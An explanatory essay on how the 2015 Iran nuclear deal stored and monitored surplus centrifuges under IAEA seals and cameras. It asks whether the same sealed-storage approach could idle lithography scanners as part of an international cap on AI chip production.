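# Sealed storage of Iran's surplus centrifuges as a model for idling lithography scanners

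## Centrifuges, scanners and the idea of sealed storage

Sealed storage means keeping intact machines out of use, with seals and surveillance that reveal any removal or use. It suits agreements that limit how much a party may produce. The owner keeps the machines it may not run, inspectors seal them, and the limit holds as long as nobody breaks the seals. Under a 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed more than 13,000 uranium centrifuges and stored them in an underground hall at Natanz, where international inspectors monitored them. Can a limit on production hold when the owner stores working machines instead of destroying them? And could the same method work for lithography scanners, the machines that print the circuits of AI chips?

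Other treaties have relied on destruction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists several. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Replacing a scrapped battleship takes years, but a stored machine may be back in use much sooner. Its restart time (the time from the decision to use it to normal production) determines how much warning the other parties get. Storage is a smaller concession than destruction, so an owner may agree to it more readily, but it also leaves the owner closer to its original capability.

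### The IAEA and the JCPOA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of its work falls under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A seal shows whether someone has opened or moved an item but does not prevent them from doing so. The agency cannot use force either. It reports what it finds, and governments decide how to respond.

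The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) is the agreement that Iran reached on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions. According to Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Iran undertook to reduce its basic IR-1 centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to about 6,100. Of these, 5,060 would keep enriching uranium at Natanz, and 1,044 would stay at a second site, Fordow, without enriching any.

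The rest were excess machines, meaning working machines beyond the number that an agreement lets their owner operate. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) required Iran to store the excess centrifuges at Natanz and their infrastructure under "IAEA continuous monitoring", the deal's term for uninterrupted verification by seals, cameras and inspector access. On 16 January 2016, Implementation Day, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken this and the other first steps, and the sanctions were lifted.

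The deal also limited Iran for 15 years to enriching uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and holding no more than 300 kilograms of it. The stockpile limit mattered because storing centrifuges does not remove the uranium they have already enriched. Together, the limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to reach a bomb if it abandoned the deal. The target was at least a year, according to *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The deal later broke down.

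### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors run on uranium containing 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons designers want around 90 per cent. The two isotopes are hard to separate chemically because they behave almost identically, so centrifuges use the difference in their mass, which is about 1 per cent.

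The operator first turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a tall, thin cylinder that spins in a vacuum. *AI Breakout Time* puts the speed at 50,000 to 100,000 revolutions per minute. The heavier molecules concentrate slightly towards the wall, so the gas nearer the axis has a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235. Two small scoops draw off two streams, one slightly enriched and one slightly depleted.

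One pass achieves very little. Plants therefore join centrifuges by pipework into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the output of the one before and sends its depleted gas back down the line. The gain compounds. If R is the ratio of uranium-235 to the rest, and each stage multiplies that ratio by a factor α, then after n stages

R(n) = αⁿ × R(0).

The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is about 0.0072 in natural uranium. At 3.67 per cent enrichment it is 0.038, about 5.3 times as high. If each stage multiplies this ratio by α = 1.2 (a round number for illustration, not a measurement of the IR-1), the operator needs ten stages to reach 3.67 per cent and about 40 to reach 90 per cent. Each stage also needs many machines side by side, since a single centrifuge handles very little gas. The six cascades that the deal left in place at Fordow held 1,044 machines, or 174 each.

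A centrifuge on its own is nearly useless to a plant. Enrichment also requires the pipes, valves and controls that make centrifuges into a cascade, so it matters that this infrastructure went into storage too.

### What a scanner does

A scanner is a lithography machine that projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, compares the process to developing a photograph. Light travels via a mask that carries the pattern to a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals, called photoresist. The exposed and unexposed parts of the photoresist react differently, and other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or deposit new material along it. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times to build up the layers of a finished chip.

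Two kinds of scanner matter here, and the difference between them is the light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners work at a wavelength of 193 nanometres; extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners work at 13.5. A standard rule of optics gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA.

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k reflects how well the factory has tuned the rest of the process, and it cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. In immersion scanners, a film of water between the last lens and the wafer raises the NA to about 1.35. The standard EUV scanner has an NA of only 0.33, but its wavelength is 14 times shorter. With k at 0.3, the formula gives about 43 nanometres for DUV immersion and 12 for EUV.

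A factory can get past the DUV limit with multiple patterning, which means splitting one dense pattern over several masks and exposing the wafer several times. Each extra exposure takes scanner time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the same machine produces fewer good wafers.

The short wavelength makes the EUV machine far harder to build. To produce the light, lasers hit 50,000 droplets of tin every second, according to VerWey. Air and glass both absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of lenses. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in 40 containers and reportedly cost $350 million in 2023. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes it. Tom's Hardware's *EU considers DUV export ban* reports that ASML is one of three companies able to build advanced DUV machines.

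AI chips need this equipment because designers want to fit as many transistors as possible on each processor, and because smaller transistors use less energy per calculation. VerWey wrote in 2024 that all of the most advanced AI chips contained parts made with EUV. Most come from versions of a single process at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run that process.

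DUV scanners are still a real, though poorer, alternative to EUV. Export controls have kept EUV scanners out of China, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how Chinese chipmakers, led by SMIC and its main customer Huawei, buy DUV immersion machines and repurpose them. Huawei's output remains a fraction of what the American-led industry makes. In *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) regards access to older machines as a more pressing concern than China's reported EUV prototype, which it does not expect to be commercially viable before 2030. A scheme that idled only EUV scanners would still let chipmakers use DUV machines instead.

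Like a centrifuge, a scanner is useless without a production line around it. But the enrichment capacity at Natanz was spread across thousands of small machines in one state programme, while scanners are few, enormous and mostly privately owned. Scanners are also not specific to AI. Some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so sealing a scanner reduces capacity for both.

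### Why cap the output of AI chips?

An output cap is an agreed ceiling on how many AI chips may be made in a period. Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips at once, so fewer chips mean fewer and smaller training runs. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose national production quotas with licences and audits. They argue that a cap leaves less hardware for unmonitored training and gives regulators time to catch up. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow yearly limits for a narrower purpose, which is to prevent any party from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty to quickly build superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

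Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, sketch the extreme version, a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. They cite forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so the hardware for truly dangerous systems may not exist yet. They also argue that rival states can easily check for themselves that nobody is producing cutting-edge chips, whereas establishing what a given chip is computing is much harder.

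All of this assumes the danger is serious. Supporters point to a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. The survey measures how worried people in the field are, not the risk itself, and someone who thinks the risk is remote has little reason to accept a cap.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the present race is worse.

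It is also unclear whether a cap would work. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) discuss a related idea, a reserve that holds back finished chips and releases them slowly. They note that it would slow AI progress without reversing it, because total computing power would still grow and the reserve would not directly affect chips already in use or progress in algorithms. Any cap above zero would likewise slow progress without reversing it, for the same reasons.

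Algorithmic progress is the harder part of that objection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a system to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a fixed stock of chips could train a system that would have needed 27 times as many chips at the start. Their draft therefore restricts research too. Barnett and colleagues, three of the same people writing a few months earlier, thought that a production moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without such restrictions. The two positions are consistent only if algorithmic progress slows sharply once new chips stop arriving. That might happen, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, but nobody has tested it. On the evidence so far, a cap on chips seems more likely to delay dangerous AI than to prevent it permanently.

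### A technical model, not a legal precedent

Iran's stored centrifuges are only a technical precedent. They show what seals and cameras can establish about an idle machine, and how soon its owner can put it back to work. In point xi of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the parties declared that its provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state", nor for fundamental principles of international law. Other governments can copy the method in a treaty of their own, but they could not cite the Iranian deal as a reason why a chipmaker or its government must accept the same method.

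We found no published proposal to put scanners into sealed storage, though a longer search might find one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two of them include caps on chip production, but none of the policies it compares involves storing or sealing scanners. The closest published ideas are the verified shutdown of whole chip factories, as in the moratorium proposed by Barnett and colleagues, and the counting and inspection of chip-making machines, as in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). *AI Breakout Time* uses the Iranian deal as a model, but it borrows the idea of a minimum breakout time, which it would set at two to three years for AI. The measures it suggests are strict oversight or a production halt at ASML.

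Another forum post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, proposes going further by eliminating the chips and factories and compensating their owners. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they chose to let chips and factories keep operating under monitoring because of their benefits. Sealing scanners would be a middle course. The machines would survive, and the safety margin would be the time needed to return one to operation.

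## What Iran removed and how far it was disabled

The safety margin depended on how far Iran had to dismantle its enrichment plants and how much of the equipment survived. Under the deal, most of the excess centrifuges went into storage whole, but Iran also had to pump resin into the pipes of one small cascade and fill a reactor vessel with concrete.

### What counted as excess

*Annex I* of the deal, published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, allowed Iran to keep 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at the Natanz Fuel Enrichment Plant for ten years, in no more than 30 cascades. All centrifuges and infrastructure at the plant "not associated with" those 5,060 machines were excess, and Iran had to move them to Hall B, an underground hall there.

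Iran had never fed uranium into its 1,008 installed IR-2m centrifuges, a more powerful second-generation model, but all of them still counted as excess. Iran also had to leave the 30 cascades it kept "in their current configurations". Engineers can enrich uranium further by changing how the same centrifuges are piped together.

This definition also made the limit easy to check, because inspectors could count the centrifuges left in the production hall instead of classifying thousands of machines one by one. Any centrifuges beyond 5,060 would break the limit.

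Iran could remove an excess IR-1 from Hall B only to replace one that had failed, and only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. The hall therefore also served as a store of spare parts, which became one of the main arguments against destroying its contents.

### How many machines

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2015) lists how many centrifuges were installed at each plant on 18 October 2015 (Adoption Day), when the deal took effect. Subtracting the number Iran could keep gives the number it had to move.

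| Location and model | Installed | Left in place | Moved to Hall B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz main plant, IR-1 | 15,420 | 5,060 | 10,360 |
| Natanz main plant, IR-2m | 1,008 | 0 | 1,008 |
| Fordow, IR-1 | 2,710 | 1,044 | 1,666 |
| Natanz pilot plant, Cascade 6, IR-1 | 164 | 0 | 164 |
| Natanz pilot plant, Cascades 4 and 5, IR-4 and IR-2m | 326 | 0 | 326 |
| Total | 19,628 | 6,104 | 13,524 |

The pilot plant, where Iran tests new models, also held 164 IR-1s that Iran disabled in place. Another 55 machines were in research lines there, and some of these stayed for permitted tests. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed the removals item by item on Implementation Day but gave no total. The figure of about 13,500 therefore comes from adding up installed machines, not from an inspector's count of Hall B.

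Published totals differ mainly because they count different sets of machines. Davenport (2015), in *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*, gave a reduction from more than 19,000 machines to 6,104. That covers the main Natanz plant and Fordow and implies that about 13,000 were removed. Critics of the deal often cited 14,000 excess machines, a figure that subtracts only the 5,060 that would go on enriching and so includes the 1,044 that stayed at Fordow. Rauf, writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, started from nearly 20,000 "operating" IR-1s. The total comes close to that only if it includes the whole pilot plant, but more than a thousand of the machines counted are then advanced models rather than IR-1s, and only about 10,000 were enriching uranium. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* rounds the Fordow figures up to about 3,000 machines held and 2,000 removed.

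Iran removed roughly two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, but the immediate loss of output was smaller. Before the deal, only 9,156 IR-1s were enriching uranium at the main Natanz plant. The deal cut that number to 5,060, a reduction of 45 per cent. The other 6,264 IR-1s removed there had been idle, so removing them reduced potential output, not current output.

All these figures cover only the machines that Iran declared. Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini pointed out in *Implementation Day Report* that the IAEA had not established how many centrifuges Iran had ever made. Inspectors counted and numbered the rotor tubes and bellows (the main parts of the spinning assembly) that Iran showed them, but could not determine whether there were others.

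### Pipes, valves and power supplies

At the main Natanz plant, Iran had to remove the pipework that carries uranium hexafluoride through the excess cascades, including the sub-headers (the branch pipes that serve a cascade), the valves and the pressure transducers, which measure the gas pressure. It also had to remove the frequency inverters, which supply the motors with high-frequency current. Operators draw off the gas after enrichment at withdrawal stations, and Iran had to remove the equipment from one that was already out of service, including its vacuum pumps and chemical traps.

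In the pilot plant, Iran emptied two full cascades of advanced machines, one of IR-2ms and one of IR-4s. It also removed the IR-1s of Cascade 6, along with their pipework and inverters.

Iran stripped Fordow more thoroughly than the main Natanz plant. It removed two cascades from the wing that would keep some machines and cleared the other wing completely, including its feed and withdrawal stations. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* then gave Iran a year from Implementation Day to remove the electrical cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps of the removed cascades, and the cleared wing's centrifuge mounting blocks. The list for Natanz doesn't include cabling, control cabinets or mounting blocks, so a crew returning centrifuges there would presumably have found much of the supporting equipment still in place.

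Removing this shared equipment adds delay because technicians have to rebuild it as well as replace the centrifuges. If one centrifuge fails in a working cascade, they can replace it and use the pipes, power and controls already there. In an empty bay, they must first rebuild the pipework and connect every machine to it. Centrifuges spin in a vacuum, so the technicians must then test the assembly for leaks. They also have to restore the power and controls and bring the machines up to speed before letting in any gas. Many of these steps must be done in order, and a single bad joint can hold up a cascade of about 170 machines. Extra workers can speed up the pipe fitting, but they can't shorten the tests by much.

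Estimates of the delay vary widely. In *JINSA (2014)*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, nonproliferation experts estimated that refitting the tubes and testing the cascades would take from several days to several months. Iran was still a beginner when the Institute for Science and International Security (2006) estimated that it would need at least a year to join its first 1,300 to 1,600 machines into cascades, install the controls, build feed and withdrawal systems and test the plant. It was much quicker by 2013, when it installed six IR-2m cascades, about 1,000 machines, between February and August, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*.

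Iran stored the shared equipment, including valves and inverters, with the centrifuges. The delay would have been longer if Iran had been required to scrap this equipment, because it would also have had to make or import replacements.

### From idle machines to concrete

The mildest step, and the easiest to reverse, applied to four cascades at Fordow, which held 696 centrifuges in all. They kept all their infrastructure except the crossover pipes that let one cascade pass its output to another. Iran had used such links to reach 20 per cent enrichment, according to JINSA's *Necessary Safeguards for a Final Deal with Iran*. Two cascades stood idle and the other two kept spinning without uranium. Iran had to remove all nuclear material from the site, so a restart would have required bringing uranium back, but little reconstruction.

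Fordow's remaining two cascades were to make stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive materials used in fields such as medicine. Iran disconnected these cascades from the uranium feed line and put their uranium pipework into monitored storage at Fordow.

The machines in Hall B were intact, so Iran could also reverse their removal, but it would have to refit them first. Excess IR-1s were supposed to stay usable because some would serve as replacements.

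Iran disabled Cascade 1 of the pilot plant more thoroughly. It removed the rotors, which are the spinning cylinders, and injected epoxy resin into the pipework. It also removed the controls and the electrical systems for vacuum, power and cooling. Set resin is hard to remove from a pipe, so anyone reviving the cascade would need new pipework. But the annex did not require Iran to destroy the rotors, so it could in principle use them again.

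At Arak, where Iran was building a heavy-water reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, it removed the reactor's core vessel, the calandria, and filled its openings with concrete. The IAEA had to be able to verify that the vessel would "not be usable for a future nuclear application", a condition the annex did not set for the centrifuges in Hall B. The step disabled that vessel effectively permanently but did not prevent Iran from building another. Iran gave up little that it still needed, because the deal provided for a redesigned reactor with a new core.

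In November 2015 Iran held about 8,300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, far above the deal's 300-kilogram limit. It could dilute the surplus to natural uranium or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. Iran would need the buyer's consent to recover what it had shipped, but it could enrich more. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal* estimated that 5,060 IR-1s could produce 1,400 to 2,000 kilograms a year, so Iran would need four to six years to replace 8,000 kilograms. It would need far less time if it also ran the stored centrifuges, so shipping uranium abroad set Iran back several years only if the machines in Hall B stayed in storage.

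### The pace of removal

Iran began removing centrifuges soon after Adoption Day. Within four weeks, by 15 November, it had removed 4,112 IR-1s and 160 IR-2ms from the main Natanz plant and 258 IR-1s from Fordow. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* (2015) gave the removal rate for the Natanz IR-1s as about 147 a day and cited a forecast by the Institute for Science and International Security that removing the rest would take another month and a half. Davenport noted that none of the first machines removed had been enriching uranium.

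In the 90 days between Adoption Day and Implementation Day, Iran removed some 13,000 centrifuges from the main Natanz plant and Fordow, an average of about 145 a day. It had good reason to hurry, because sanctions relief depended on the IAEA's confirmation.

Removing Fordow's remaining cabling, cabinets, pumps and mounting blocks took another year. Amano (2017), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran Concerning Centrifuge Removal*, confirmed that inspectors had verified on 15 January 2017, a day before the deadline, the removal and the transfer to Natanz. Some of Fordow's centrifuges may have reached Hall B only during that year, since the ones Iran had already removed by November 2015 were still in Fordow's cascade hall that month.

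The speed at which Iran removed centrifuges is a poor guide to how fast it could reinstall them, because installation also involves balancing rotors, finding leaks and running cascades up to speed. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, written by a former American official shortly before the final deal, reports that Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the year after. The second year's rate was about 16 a day, a ninth of the rate at which Iran later removed IR-1s from Natanz.

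### Should the machines have been destroyed?

Storing the excess centrifuges was a compromise from the start. An early proposal described by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation would have kept them and their piping under IAEA monitoring until Iran needed them as replacements or destroyed them. A looser option was to let Iran leave excess machines installed but not enriching. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Five Compromises to Avoid in a Comprehensive Agreement with Iran* warned against this arrangement, but the deal later allowed something close to it for a few cascades at Fordow.

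David Albright, the institute's president and a former weapons inspector, told the US Senate in December 2014 that any deal needed "adequate irreversibility". He complained in his testimony, *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal* (2014), that many of Iran's offers "can be undone on short order". He also said that negotiators would have difficulty devising storage that took six to twelve months to reverse. His institute had studied disablement, which delays a restart without destroying equipment. According to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), the institute could not find even a hypothetical method for Iran that would take more than six months to reverse. North Korea, the only country where anyone had tried disablement, had undone many of the steps faster than expected.

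JINSA called for all excess infrastructure to be permanently destroyed or, failing that, stored at a remote site under the IAEA's control. After the text came out, the Bipartisan Policy Center objected that Iran would store its spares "only feet away" from where it would have to reinstall them. Distance would probably have mattered less than this suggests, because moving centrifuges by lorry takes days, while refitting them takes weeks or months. A remote site would mainly have made it more obvious if Iran took them back.

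The critics' central claim was that Iran had kept its capacity. They were right about the hardware. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, the removed centrifuges were intact, and the piping, cooling systems and electronics were stored with them. But Iran could not use that capacity on Implementation Day, because centrifuges stored in Hall B do not enrich uranium. The claim matters only if Iran could bring the machines back into operation quickly enough to shorten its breakout time.

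The Brookings author thought it could not. Installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of centrifuges takes a long time, he argued, and crews that rush tend to break them. Even in its two fastest years Iran had not installed 13,000. That is true, but Iran would not have needed all 13,000. Each reinstalled machine would have added to output from then on, so the first few thousand would have contributed the most.

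A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that 5,060 IR-1s alone would need 12 months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. If Iran also reinstalls r machines a month at a steady pace, the breakout time T, in months, satisfies

5,060 × T + ½ × r × T² = 5,060 × 12.

At 500 machines a month, the rate of 2012–13, T comes to about eight and a half months. This estimate is too short in one respect, because it assumes each machine works from the day it arrives, whereas a cascade has to be complete first. It is too long in two others. It treats every returning machine as an IR-1, although the IR-2ms were more powerful, and it uses a rate from a period when Iran was still building up its stock of centrifuges, whereas the machines in Hall B already existed.

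Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, warned that Iran could reinstall everything in 45 days, and the Belfer Center brief called this plausible. At the main Natanz plant, that would mean reinstalling about 250 machines a day, some 15 times the pace of 2012–13. Salehi had an interest in making the threat look credible. If he was right, the same arithmetic gives a breakout time of about four months.

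Analysts disagreed about whether the official breakout estimate of one year already allowed for reinstallation. The Brookings author wrote that the time needed to reinstall machines was a significant factor in the estimate. Alan Kuperman, a University of Texas professor, replied in an exchange carried by the Belfer Center that the estimate seemed to be based on the assumption that no stored machine would ever return. Albright's testimony gives Kuperman some support. Albright linked a breakout time of 12 months to a programme of about 4,000 to 5,000 IR-1s with small uranium stocks. That is close to what the deal let Iran run, so a 12-month estimate could include few extra machines. After Implementation Day, Albright and colleagues put the breakout time at 7 to 13 months, where the low figure assumed that Iran reinstalled its IR-2ms.

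Defenders had a stronger argument when they said that reinstallation would be visible. Inspectors could hardly miss thousands of centrifuges leaving a sealed hall, and even the Bipartisan Policy Center accepted that a breakout from Hall B would be detectable. But this holds only while inspectors have access. Other governments would also need time to respond, so a visible restart would reassure them only if it was slow.

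The Brookings author also argued that destroying the IR-1s would backfire, because Iran would then demand a factory to make replacements, and a legitimate factory would make a secret one harder to spot. The deal partly supports this argument. On Implementation Day the IAEA confirmed that Iran was making no replacement IR-1s, because it had more than 500 in stock. But Iran had about 12,000 excess IR-1s, so it could have destroyed thousands and still held more than 500. The argument does not apply to the IR-2ms, because excess machines could replace only failed ones of the same type, and Iran was not allowed to run any IR-2m cascades. The critics' case was therefore strongest for the thousand or so IR-2ms, which shortened the breakout time most and had no use as spares.

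Destroying the centrifuges would not have removed Iran's capability permanently either. Iran knew how to make centrifuges, and at its 2012–13 pace it could have installed 13,000 new ones in a little over two years once its factories were running again. But destruction would have given the inspectors watching those factories more warning than storage did.

The dispute returned after Iran began to deploy advanced centrifuges in larger numbers. JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges* reports that the Institute for Science and International Security estimated Iran's breakout time would be only five to six months if it mothballed those machines instead of destroying them. An owner has to bring back fewer stored machines if each one can produce more.

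## How inspectors watched the stored centrifuges

Storing the centrifuges in Hall B limited Iran's enrichment only as long as inspectors could tell they were still there. The IAEA could not keep an inspector beside about 13,500 machines for 15 years, so it relied on seals, cameras and regular visits. Together these give inspectors continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what has happened to an item since they last checked it.

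The record also has to be up to date. If the owner needs T days to bring stored machines back into use, and inspectors discover the removal after d days, other governments have

warning time = T − d.

If Salehi's figure of 45 days was right, a daily check would have given about 44 days' warning, while a check every three months might have given none.

### Building the record

In its 2016 reports on Iran, the IAEA did not describe how it arranged the seals and cameras in Hall B, but its general procedure is public.

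Inspectors first count the items and record what identifies each one, because a seal can show that nobody has changed the contents of a room but not what those contents are. In Iran they numbered rotor tubes and bellows. These parts sit inside the casing of an assembled centrifuge, so inspectors presumably could not reread the numbers at each visit without taking machines apart.

Next, the items need an enclosure. The IAEA calls this containment, which its safeguards glossary defines as the structural features of a building, container or piece of equipment that stop anyone from reaching or moving the items undetected. An underground hall works well because it probably has few entrances. Inspectors then put seals across the openings. When they return, they have to check the enclosure and the wire or cable as well as the seal itself, because someone could have breached the wall and left the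 seal intact.

Cameras cover the space inside or around the enclosure. The model the IAEA brought into routine use from 2012 can take up to one picture a second, according to the IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*. It can also take pictures when an electronic seal signals it. The camera's housing reveals tampering, and encryption protects the images. A dark hall produces an inconclusive record, so the IAEA developed a battery-powered backup lamp.

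Inspectors use software that picks out the frames in which the scene changes, so they don't have to watch every image. In 2025 the IAEA was introducing image recognition to shorten the work further. Footage of a store is easy to review because hardly anything should move there, whereas a camera in a busy production hall records constant legitimate activity.

Finally, the inspectors return, check the seals against their earlier records, review the images, and compare both with what the owner has declared. If everything agrees, they can conclude that the contents have not changed since the last visit without counting them all again.

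A mismatch does not prove that anything is missing, because someone may have broken a seal by accident or in an emergency. The owner should then normally tell the IAEA by the fastest means available. The IAEA notes that inspectors can settle such an anomaly only by verifying the items themselves.

They may be able to do this by sampling. Suppose the seals on a store of N machines have failed and someone may have swapped m of the machines for dummies. If inspectors open n machines at random, their chance of finding at least one dummy is roughly

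P = 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ.

If 174 of the 13,524 stored machines were dummies, as many as one cascade held at Fordow, inspectors would have to open about 230 machines to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. That is a lot of work but feasible. However, even a perfect recount can't show whether a machine now back in its place spent the previous months enriching uranium somewhere else, so a gap in the record is hard to repair.

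Seals can fail, so the IAEA backs them with surveillance. It also has independent specialists look for weaknesses in its sealing systems before it uses them. If nuclear material would be difficult to verify again, the agency normally applies two containment or surveillance measures together, so that it depends less on either one. That rule doesn't concern centrifuges, but thousands of assembled centrifuges would seem to be difficult to verify again too.

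### Metal, fibre-optic and electronic seals

The simplest seal is a metal cap about the size of a coin, a design the IAEA has used since the 1960s. The IAEA's *Small device big effect* explains that an inspector runs a wire around the item being sealed, threads it through the base of the seal and snaps the cap on. The IAEA photographs the random scratches and solder smears inside the cap beforehand. To check the seal, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the pieces back to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the photographs. A metal seal is cheap and needs no power, but it doesn't record when it was opened, and the IAEA gets no result until an inspector has visited and brought the seal back to headquarters.

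The fibre-optic seal, called COBRA, uses a loop of many plastic fibres instead of a wire. Closing it cuts some of the fibres at random. When an inspector shines a light into the loop, the fibre ends form a pattern unique to that seal, and the inspector photographs this pattern at installation and at each check. The inspector gets the result on the spot without removing the seal. But like the metal cap, a COBRA seal does not record when someone broke it.

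The electronic seal in use when the deal took effect was the Electronic Optical Sealing System, or EOSS. It sends a pulse of light around a fibre loop about eight times a second to confirm that the loop is closed, and it stores the date, time and duration of every opening. A single loop can be more than a kilometre long. If someone opens the housing, the electronics erase the encryption keys, so the seal can no longer authenticate its data. The main batteries last two years, so an inspector has to service the seal or connect it to outside power.

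| Seal | How inspectors recognise it | What it can show | When they learn of an opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Scratches and solder marks inside the cap | Whether someone has opened it | After cutting it off and examining it in Vienna |
| COBRA | Pattern of cut fibres | Whether someone has opened it | At the next visit |
| EOSS | Encrypted identity | Every opening and closing, with its time and duration | When they read it, on the spot or from a distance |

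The electronic seal suited Hall B because Iran had a right to take out spare centrifuges, and a metal seal would have had to come off every time an enclosure was opened. The IAEA handbook recommends EOSS for long installations that need periodic access, and allows the operator's own staff to attach one if inspectors check it before anyone takes it off. But a seal log only records when someone opened a door. Inspectors need the cameras or a count to establish whether 48 or 49 centrifuges went through it.

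In 2016 the IAEA was issuing and checking about 16,000 simple metal seals a year, compared with about 2,000 COBRA seals, which it typically fitted alongside metal ones. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a new passive seal that inspectors can verify in place, which is gradually replacing the metal cap, and a successor to EOSS that was in use at eight facilities in four states.

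The same report covers a laser curtain that detects anyone entering a defined storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal every container separately. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had installed it at five facilities. The IAEA also put the availability of its cameras, electronic seals and other unattended equipment above 99.9 per cent, but that figure reflects how rarely the equipment breaks down and doesn't measure how well it would withstand tampering by a determined owner.

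### What the deal allowed inspectors to do

Inspectors' right to watch Hall B came from the JCPOA alone. The ordinary safeguards rules do not put machinery under constant watch, and this includes idle centrifuges with no uranium in them. Iran's basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA centres on nuclear material. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that Iran began to apply provisionally on Implementation Day, gives inspectors more information and wider access. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016), continuous surveillance of the places where Iran made and stored centrifuges went beyond even the Protocol.

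Paragraph 70 of the deal's first annex gave the IAEA authority it otherwise lacked to monitor the stored centrifuges and infrastructure continuously for 15 years. Inspectors were to verify that the equipment stayed in storage and that Iran used it only to replace failed machines. Paragraph 71 gave them regular access to the relevant buildings at Natanz for the same period, including daily access if they asked.

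Daily access kept the detection delay short. The clause that critics of the deal emphasized, which allowed a dispute over access to run for 24 days or more, did not apply to Hall B. *Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter of a Belfer Center guide, explains that this procedure was for suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. The chapter adds that under the Additional Protocol, inspectors already working at a declared nuclear site could ask to see any other location there at two hours' notice.

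Under paragraph 67 of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Iran would for 15 years or longer let the IAEA use electronic seals "which communicate their status within nuclear sites". The words "within nuclear sites" meant that the seals could send their status to inspectors at Natanz, and instruments could send readings to an IAEA office there, but the IAEA could not transmit the data straight to Vienna as it does from some other countries. The IAEA Bulletin reported that surveillance systems in Iran were transmitting more images "to the IAEA" each day, but this presumably means to IAEA offices on site.

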